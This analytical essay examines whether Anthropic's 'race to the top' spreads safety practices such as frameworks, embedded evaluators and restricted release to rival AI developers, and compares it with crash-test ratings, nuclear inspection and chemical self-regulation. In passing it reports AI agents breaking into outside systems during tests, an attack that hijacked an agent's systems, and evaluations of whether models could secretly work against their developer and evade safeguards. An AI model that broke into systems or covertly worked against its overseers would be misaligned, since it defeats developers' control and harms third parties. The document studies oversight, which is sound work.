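In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how Amodei uses the premise. He complained that Amodei said flatly that others would go ahead regardless, and thereby ruled out doing very much. Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 answers part of this complaint.

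### The risk depends on how developers build it

Amodei says developers can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. He recalls people imagining AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, which he thinks is wrong. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built systems may also be among the best defences against badly built ones.

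Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from the economic and social ones. But he says Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good engineering and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable systems. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that copied all of Anthropic's practices would still be dangerous.

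Amodei has two possible replies. One is that researchers can now learn a great deal by studying current models, whereas slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. The other is that the standard keeps rising, because once rivals match a practice, Anthropic has to come up with a new one to stay ahead.

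But a rising standard may still be too low. Recruits and customers choose among the companies that exist, so a developer can win them by being more careful than its rivals while still being unsafe. If Mowshowitz's objection is right, the race to the top could achieve only so much, even if every other premise were true. Whether he is right is mainly a technical question about how hard it is to control very capable systems, and competition can't settle it.

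### A careful developer can stay competitive

Amodei says Anthropic aims to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". The company's growth is his best evidence. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue rose roughly tenfold in a year to $1 billion and then passed $4 billion, while the company kept testing products even when competitors were about to release theirs. By late November 2026, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year.

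Some safety precautions have a known cost. In 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Observer, Amodei said they account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models.

Amodei gave a longer list in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine decisions on it that had lost Anthropic money or position. The company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei said this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,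 accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic's decision in several cases.

A harder objection is that Anthropic may have stayed competitive by giving up the precautions that would have held it back most. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

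So the evidence supports a limited version of the premise. A successful developer can absorb a 5 per cent rise in running costs or a four-month delay to one model, but nobody has shown that it could stop for a year and recover. Outside shareholders may also reduce how much cost or delay it can accept. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that a week after Anthropic's listing, its shares fell below their listing-day price.

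Anthropic's success doesn't show that safety caused it, either. Customers may have bought its coding tools because the tools were good. The company's success shows that a developer can be careful about safety and still succeed commercially, but a rival that cares only about profit will copy a practice only if it believes the practice is profitable.

### How good practice could influence rivals

The recruiting channel is the one that Amodei describes in most detail. It has four steps:

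1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. A candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few such conversations, those companies take more interest in X, because they are losing people over it.

He says that the last step follows "almost without fail", and that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a practice like this. This mechanism is plausible because the companies compete for a small pool of researchers, and losing a few can hurt a company.

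Amodei's main example is interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI models. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, led early work on it. In the 2024 interview, Amodei said the work had no commercial use for three or four years but attracted recruits. He said he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

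Mowshowitz thinks this dynamic usually has good effects, but he worries that the recruits' answers may not be sincere. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not they mean it, so rivals may overestimate how much X matters to researchers. There is also little evidence besides Amodei's own account. Amodei prompts the message himself, and nobody has published a survey of what candidates tell the companies they reject. His interpretability example doesn't show how much the recruits contributed, since he says that some companies took up the research because it inspired them and others because they wanted to look responsible.

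Publication is a simpler way for safety techniques to spread. Once Anthropic describes a technique openly, a rival can use it without paying to invent it. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei shares the company's work on interpretability and on constitutional AI, a way of training models to follow written principles. Rivals can copy a technique even if customers and recruits don't reward them for it, but they are most likely to do so when it is cheap to use or also improves the product.

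The press and the public can put reputational pressure on companies. If one company adopts a practice, journalists can ask the others why they haven't. As Amodei said in 2024, "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." He thinks people underestimate all these effects because they are informal and spread across many decisions, rather like Adam Smith's invisible hand.

Customers seem to put less pressure on developers, and Amodei says only that they "sometimes" have a similar effect. They complain when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, which gives its developer and rivals a reason to fix their models. But they have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. Anthropic's biological safeguards block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic keeps the safeguards even though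 this careful practice, which everyone can see, loses it customers.

The last channel is government. Detailed public reports about risk help outsiders judge what developers are doing, and lawmakers can model rules on practices developers already use. Amodei said in 2024 that some key ideas in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, resembled Anthropic's safety framework. This channel could matter more than the others, because a law also binds companies that don't care what recruits, journalists or customers think.

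### Practices that outsiders can't see

Except for the publication of techniques, all these channels depend on outsiders knowing what a developer does. Suppose a practice costs a developer *C*, the goodwill it would earn if outsiders could confirm it is worth *R*, and the probability that they can confirm it is *v*. A developer that cares only about its own interests will adopt the practice if

*vR* > *C*.

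Publishing a detailed report on a model's tests costs little and is easy to see. If *C* is 1, *R* is 3 and *v* is 0.9, the developer expects 2.7 points of goodwill for a cost of 1, so it publishes. Waiting before using a new model in the company's own research is costly and hard to see. If *C* is 10, *R* is 20 and *v* is 0.1, the developer expects 2 points for a cost of 10, so it doesn't wait. These numbers are invented, but they show how competition can favour the report even when waiting would do far more for safety and would earn more goodwill if people could check it.

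Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work, is an example of the second kind, hidden caution, since a company that announced the same rule and ignored it would get the same credit. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps, so Anthropic may lengthen its wait, but the gap is what one would expect if competition rewarded hidden caution too little.

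In October, Calvin made the related charge that the separate compliance framework supplementing Anthropic's main safety policy had no binding rules on internal deployment, meaning the use of models inside the company. Outsiders can see less of this use than any other. Amodei defended the framework by saying that Anthropic needed flexibility.

One answer is that employees, unlike customers, know whether their company follows its own rules. They may tell friends at other companies or people thinking of joining, so competition for staff may reward some practices that the public never sees. But employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet about failures.

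Embedded evaluators are a better answer because they raise *v*. In the example above, raising *v* from 0.1 to 0.6 would make the benefit of waiting 12 points, against a loss of 10. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too.

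Evaluators can't check everything. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

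An evaluator inside the company could tell these apart and check the company's records to see whether it had held a new model for 14 days. Measuring how fast AI is improving itself would be harder. The columnist says nobody has yet built the "speedometer" that a limit on that speed would need.

### Whether enough rivals copy

Anthropic loses its advantage when the strategy works. The company that introduces a practice gains little if rivals copy it at once, so a developer interested only in profit would prefer practices that are hard to copy. But the rest of the world gains little unless rivals do copy them. The race to the top therefore relies partly on the leading company wanting to lose its advantage, and market forces alone don't explain why it would.

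Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known objection to relying on copying in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). He agrees that competition can improve safety somewhat, but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Copying can also be slow. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler concludes that a race to the top must be combined with a legal minimum standard for all developers. In a later interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, he also discusses international rules and audits before anyone trains a superintelligent model.

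A hypothetical example shows why the slowest companies matter so much. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If three of them cut their own risk to 1 per cent by copying safer practices, the total falls by about half, to 21 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the other two. If all five do, the total falls to 5 per cent.

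Amodei largely agrees with Adler. In the 2024 interview he used almost the same example, saying that for some dangers it doesn't matter that three companies out of five are safe if the other two aren't. This claim is too strong, because three safe companies do reduce the total risk. He added that nobody can trust companies, including his own, to keep to voluntary plans without someone watching. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models.

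Adler acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had never claimed a race to the top was enough by itself. His objection therefore applies mainly to people who cite voluntary progress as a reason to do without laws. It still matters to Anthropic's case, because the company joined the race years before any such law existed. Without one, the benefit of its presence depends on how many rivals copy it voluntarily and how quickly.

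### Leading has more influence but speeds up the field

Amodei admits in the November essay that there is "a real tension" in his strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

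The acceleration has at least two sources. A strong new model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and Anthropic also puts its own money and staff into faster progress. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing custom chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but the spending may still speed up the race.

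Extending the arithmetic of the previous example shows what the argument has to establish. Suppose four developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful fifth developer with a 1 per cent chance is deciding whether to join.

| Effect of the careful developer on its four rivals | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| It doesn't join | 34% |
| It joins and has no effect on them | 35% |
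| It joins, and copying cuts each rival's risk to 8% | 29% |
| It joins, and faster racing raises each rival's risk to 12% | 41% |

The argument depends mainly on whether the careful developer's example makes its rivals safer by more than its competition makes them less safe. The developer's own risk matters little, but if the two effects cancel out, that risk leaves the world slightly worse off than if the developer had stayed out. Nobody has measured either effect. Outsiders can look for practices that rivals copied, but to estimate how much the competition sped up the field, they would have to know how fast it would have moved without Anthropic.

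Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers this a bad exchange because, if the practices at the top are inadequate, the extra speed does more harm than copying them does good. He also asks why Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

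Anthropic's other statements about the need to be at the frontier are stronger. Calvin complained about a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". In his October reply, Amodei said that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin paraphrased this as saying that the strategy only works there.

These differences matter because a company could be at the frontier without being first. If a close second has almost as much influence as the leader, Anthropic could take that position and keep most of the benefit while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. But if influence falls off sharply behind the leader, Anthropic has to choose between influence and a slower race. Amodei supports the view that the difference is large only with his own experience, a lesson he says he has "learned repeatedly".

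## Whether safety practices have spread from one AI developer to others

Apart from Amodei's experience, the best evidence on whether rivals copy Anthropic is the public record of which developers adopted each practice and when. Three practices have clearly spread since 2023: safety frameworks, embedded evaluators, and the restricted release of models with dangerous hacking abilities.

A safety practice can spread without one developer copying another. Two developers may both adopt it because a government asked them to, because the same incident alarmed them, or because they fear the same lawsuits. Staff who believe in it may also take it with them when they change jobs. In each of these cases, the developer acts for a reason other than losing recruits or customers to a more careful rival.

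Timing helps to separate the explanations, because a company that copies a rival should act soon after the rival does, whereas companies responding to a summit or an incident should act around the date of that event. Similar wording also suggests copying, since companies that solve a problem independently seldom make all the same arbitrary choices. If competition for staff is the cause, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should copy it first. Internal records of why executives made a decision would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

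These three cases also can't show how often developers copy each other, because practices that spread are easier to notice than ones that don't, such as Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. A fairer test would take every safety practice Anthropic introduced in a given period, calculate the proportion its rivals adopted within 18 months, and do the same for OpenAI's and Google's practices. If the proportions were equal, safety practices would be spreading, but Anthropic would have no special influence.

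### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind and says that other leading companies followed suit. The policy sorted models into safety levels by what they could do in tests, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reached a higher level, Anthropic would not release it until stronger safeguards were ready.

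| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | 0 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a trial version | 3 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul | 8 |
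| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework | 17 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summit in Paris; xAI publishes a draft | 17 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes a full version | 23 |

The later frameworks have the same basic design of tests, thresholds and safeguards as Anthropic's, but the details differ. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and models acting on their own. Anthropic's thresholds didn't cover persuasion, so OpenAI adapted the design to its own concerns.

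A company can also adopt thresholds that are not demanding. One condition for release in xAI's 2025 framework was that a model should answer dishonestly less than half the time on a particular honesty test.

Promises to stop development did not spread as well as the thresholds and tests. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. OpenAI and Meta promised only to stop developing a particular model if its risk remained critical despite safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would either put a model on hold or take other precautions. Anthropic dropped its broader promise in February 2026.

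Government pressure probably explains much of the timing. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. At Seoul, 16 companies, including all five in the table, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit, to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published its draft as the summit opened. Since both had gone more than 16 months without one, the deadline explains the timing better than a sudden fear of losing recruits.

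The case for copying is stronger for OpenAI, which published its policy five months before the Seoul summit and competes with Anthropic for the same safety researchers. But both companies also had a common source of ideas in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR began as a project called ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. It published its own description of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic published its policy. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that the group had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and others on informal tests before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since become another shared source through its reports on thresholds, tests, safeguards and outside assessors.

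Staff moves between companies are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, so the two companies may have inherited some of the same ideas. But the best-known later move can't explain the framework, because it was from OpenAI to Anthropic and came months after OpenAI published the framework. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on keeping very capable AI under control, left for Anthropic in 2024.

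Anthropic's example may also have influenced Meta and xAI through governments, even if competition for staff and customers had little effect on them. The officials who drafted the Seoul commitments could point to three existing safety frameworks, and without those they might have asked for something vaguer.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testing was already common before anyone promised embedded evaluators, but it was usually brief. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes evaluators who received an early version of a model and could publish their findings only after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted them. Anthropic had gone further in one case, giving employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety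 Research* (2025).

Access grew in early 2026. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and examine unpublished evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

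On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He said they would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access".

Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that no one who does significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

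METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is more independent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

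Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from its independent evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

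OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four evaluators working on different terms. The table compares these evaluators with METR's team at Anthropic. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training a model by rewarding it for good results.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
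| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; free contact only with approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a second, broader project still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
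| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the projects but says the access is nothing like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says it matters that evaluators can talk freely to staff, because staff tell them what they are missing.

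Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

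OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That may be a reasonable start, but by the end of November OpenAI had come much closer to matching what Anthropic had promised than what Anthropic had done.

The pledge itself is the clearest example of copying in the three cases. Altman made it on the same day as Amodei, in almost the same words. No summit deadline or new law fell on that date, and embedded evaluators were only one of many possible responses to that summer's incidents.

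OpenAI's programme has more possible causes. The company had already hosted two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, from 21 July to 11 August, a month before the pledge. They had access to internal code and documents and to some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary, and the researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In March, METR had described a similar three-week exercise by one of its researchers at Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted to match that exercise, or METR may have offered the same service to both companies.

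The break-in at Hugging Face also put pressure on both companies, because each had agents that got into outside systems during tests. On 11 September, Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had called in late July for a way to slow development, and that Altman had already told staff OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies. OpenAI was therefore reconsidering its position before Amodei's essay appeared.

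Government pressure followed at the end of September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a White House accord that included independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cited this accord when it announced its four evaluators, in the same week that California sued the company over a "loss of control" of its systems. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord may be why OpenAI acted in November, or it may just have been easier to cite because it was a weaker promise than Altman's.

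Evidence from inside OpenAI could help settle this. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, says he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised it, and got no good answer. His account suggests the pledge gave staff a standard to appeal to but didn't settle the terms of access. If executives' messages from September to November come out in the California lawsuit, they may show whether the company was thinking about Anthropic, the White House or the courts.

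### Restricted release of models that can hack

Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. After rating the model "critical" for cybersecurity, it began gradually releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

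Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of Amodei's claim that this delay used up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. If the February models were about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had them two months before OpenAI released anything equal, and it had lost that lead by the time it released Fable 5. But OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it, so Anthropic's real lead in February was probably shorter than two months. It is plausible that the delay lost Anthropic a lead, but the length of that lead is uncertain.

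OpenAI's decision came five months after Anthropic's, so OpenAI may have copied it, but OpenAI also had its own reasons and precedents. Its framework had covered cybersecurity since 2023 and required it to add safeguards once a model became dangerous enough. In February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI began giving vetted security professionals fuller access to its models' hacking abilities. In 2019, it had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, partly to see whether people would misuse it. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI then, so both companies could have drawn on that experience.

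Both companies also faced the same technical change in the same year. A developer that sold an unrestricted hacking tool would risk lawsuits and government action whatever its rivals did. Restricting access can also be good business, since security companies will pay for a tool that attackers can't get. Restricted release is therefore the weakest of the three cases as evidence of copying, although Anthropic's example may have made OpenAI's decision easier to defend to customers.

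A developer with little to fear from American courts or regulators would be a better test. If a Chinese developer that usually publishes its models for anyone to download built one as capable as Mythos and withheld it, citing Anthropic's example, fear of liability would be unlikely to explain the decision, though the Chinese government might have ordered it.

### From voluntary practice to law

Governments have made parts of the safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1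 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315.

The European Union (EU) published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A developer can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign.

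These rules adopt the parts of the frameworks that had spread most widely: written plans, tests and public reports. California and New York let each developer choose its own thresholds, and neither state requires a developer to stop training when it crosses one. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The EU code is stricter on this point. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, although the developer defines what is acceptable.

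Voluntary practice made these laws easier to pass, because lawmakers could require what the largest companies already said they did. Anthropic also supported such laws directly. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress that year against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's lobbying probably wasn't decisive. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

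Once a law requires large developers to publish frameworks, a new framework is no longer evidence that a developer copied a rival. The law also covers companies that competition barely affected, providing the legal minimum that Adler asked for. Outside testing was already moving toward government before these laws took effect. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with American and British government institutes. Testers at the American institute found a way to take over computer systems that an OpenAI agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time.

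Neither California nor New York requires embedded evaluators. Amodei has asked Congress to require them, but until a law does, Anthropic and OpenAI can each decide which outsiders to admit and what to show them.

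## When competition raised safety in other industries

Safety frameworks and embedded evaluators are too new for anyone to know how well they will hold up. In older industries, crash-test ratings, mutual inspection of nuclear plants, a chemical industry safety programme and vehicle emission rules have run long enough for researchers to judge the results.

### Crash-test ratings for cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes a rating for each. In 1995 it began a test in which 40 per cent of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* quotes the institute as saying that fewer than 20 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating that year and virtually all did by 2012. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, about one vehicle in five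 at first earned a good rating in a side test that began in 2003, and nearly all current designs do.

Better ratings also correspond to fewer deaths on the road. Using 14 years of crash data, the institute found that drivers of cars rated good in the 1995 test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70 per cent less likely to die in a left-side crash. For a newer frontal test, the difference was only 12 per cent. Differences between the drivers might explain some of this, but probably not a gap of 70 per cent.

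That newer test, which began in 2012, crashes only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models to do better in it. The institute had tested eight models before and after the changes, and the crash pushed 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the cabin in the new versions. But in three cases the risk of injury went up, because the carmaker hadn't adjusted the seat belts and airbags to suit the new structure.

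Some carmakers also strengthened only the side that the institute tested. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Concerned Vehicles with Good Driver-Side Crash Protection May Leave Passengers* (2016) reports that only one of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings protected the passenger equally well. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017, and most vehicles now do well there too. It has kept making its tests harder as carmakers catch up. Its 2021 side-impact test involves 82 per cent more energy than the old one.

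Carmakers had a commercial reason to respond. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* says that sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41 per cent in the week after it did well in the 2012 test. When the institute rated small SUVs the next year, sales of the well-rated Subaru Forester rose 14 per cent in a week, while those of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell 2 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect because they cover only one week, and the *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* counts only the dealers who supplied sales figures. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships, but at least a month after the announcement. Even so, carmakers had a reason to respond as long as they believed that ratings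 affected sales.

European carmakers at first fought the equivalent programme, Euro NCAP. The AA, a British motoring organisation, recounts in *Euro NCAP* that they called the tests so severe that no car could ever earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in its group to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997). The Rover 100 got one star, and its maker withdrew it from sale within months.

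Euro NCAP also rated how well each car protected pedestrians, but carmakers barely responded to these ratings. According to the European Commission, when the best cars were already earning five stars for protecting their occupants, fewer than 7 per cent of the cars tested had earned three stars for protecting pedestrians, and only one had earned four. The Commission expected improvement only once a new law took effect. A likely reason for the difference is that car buyers care more about their own safety than about that of strangers. A lack of information can't explain it, because the same organisation published both ratings.

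### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO's surprising success in changing the industry's standards and management. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

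They also had a financial stake in one another's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any reactor. The commentator Devanney says that this made every plant an insurer of the others, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also credits the inspectors, who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look for problems. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also credits INPO's contact with workers, managers and senior executives at each company.

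INPO could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Rees based his account on well over one hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how INPO worked but can't establish how much of the improvement it caused. The whole industry took part, so there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members, and the government was tightening its own rules in the same years. Regulation limited economic competition between the power companies, so an operator could share what it knew about safety without losing customers to companies that used it. INPO is therefore better evidence for cooperation under threat than for a race to the top.

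### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a similar fear. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

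The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, taken from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme.

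Members polluted more than similar firms, and King and Lenox found no sign that joining helped. In a simple comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared only with its own earlier record, though that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly.

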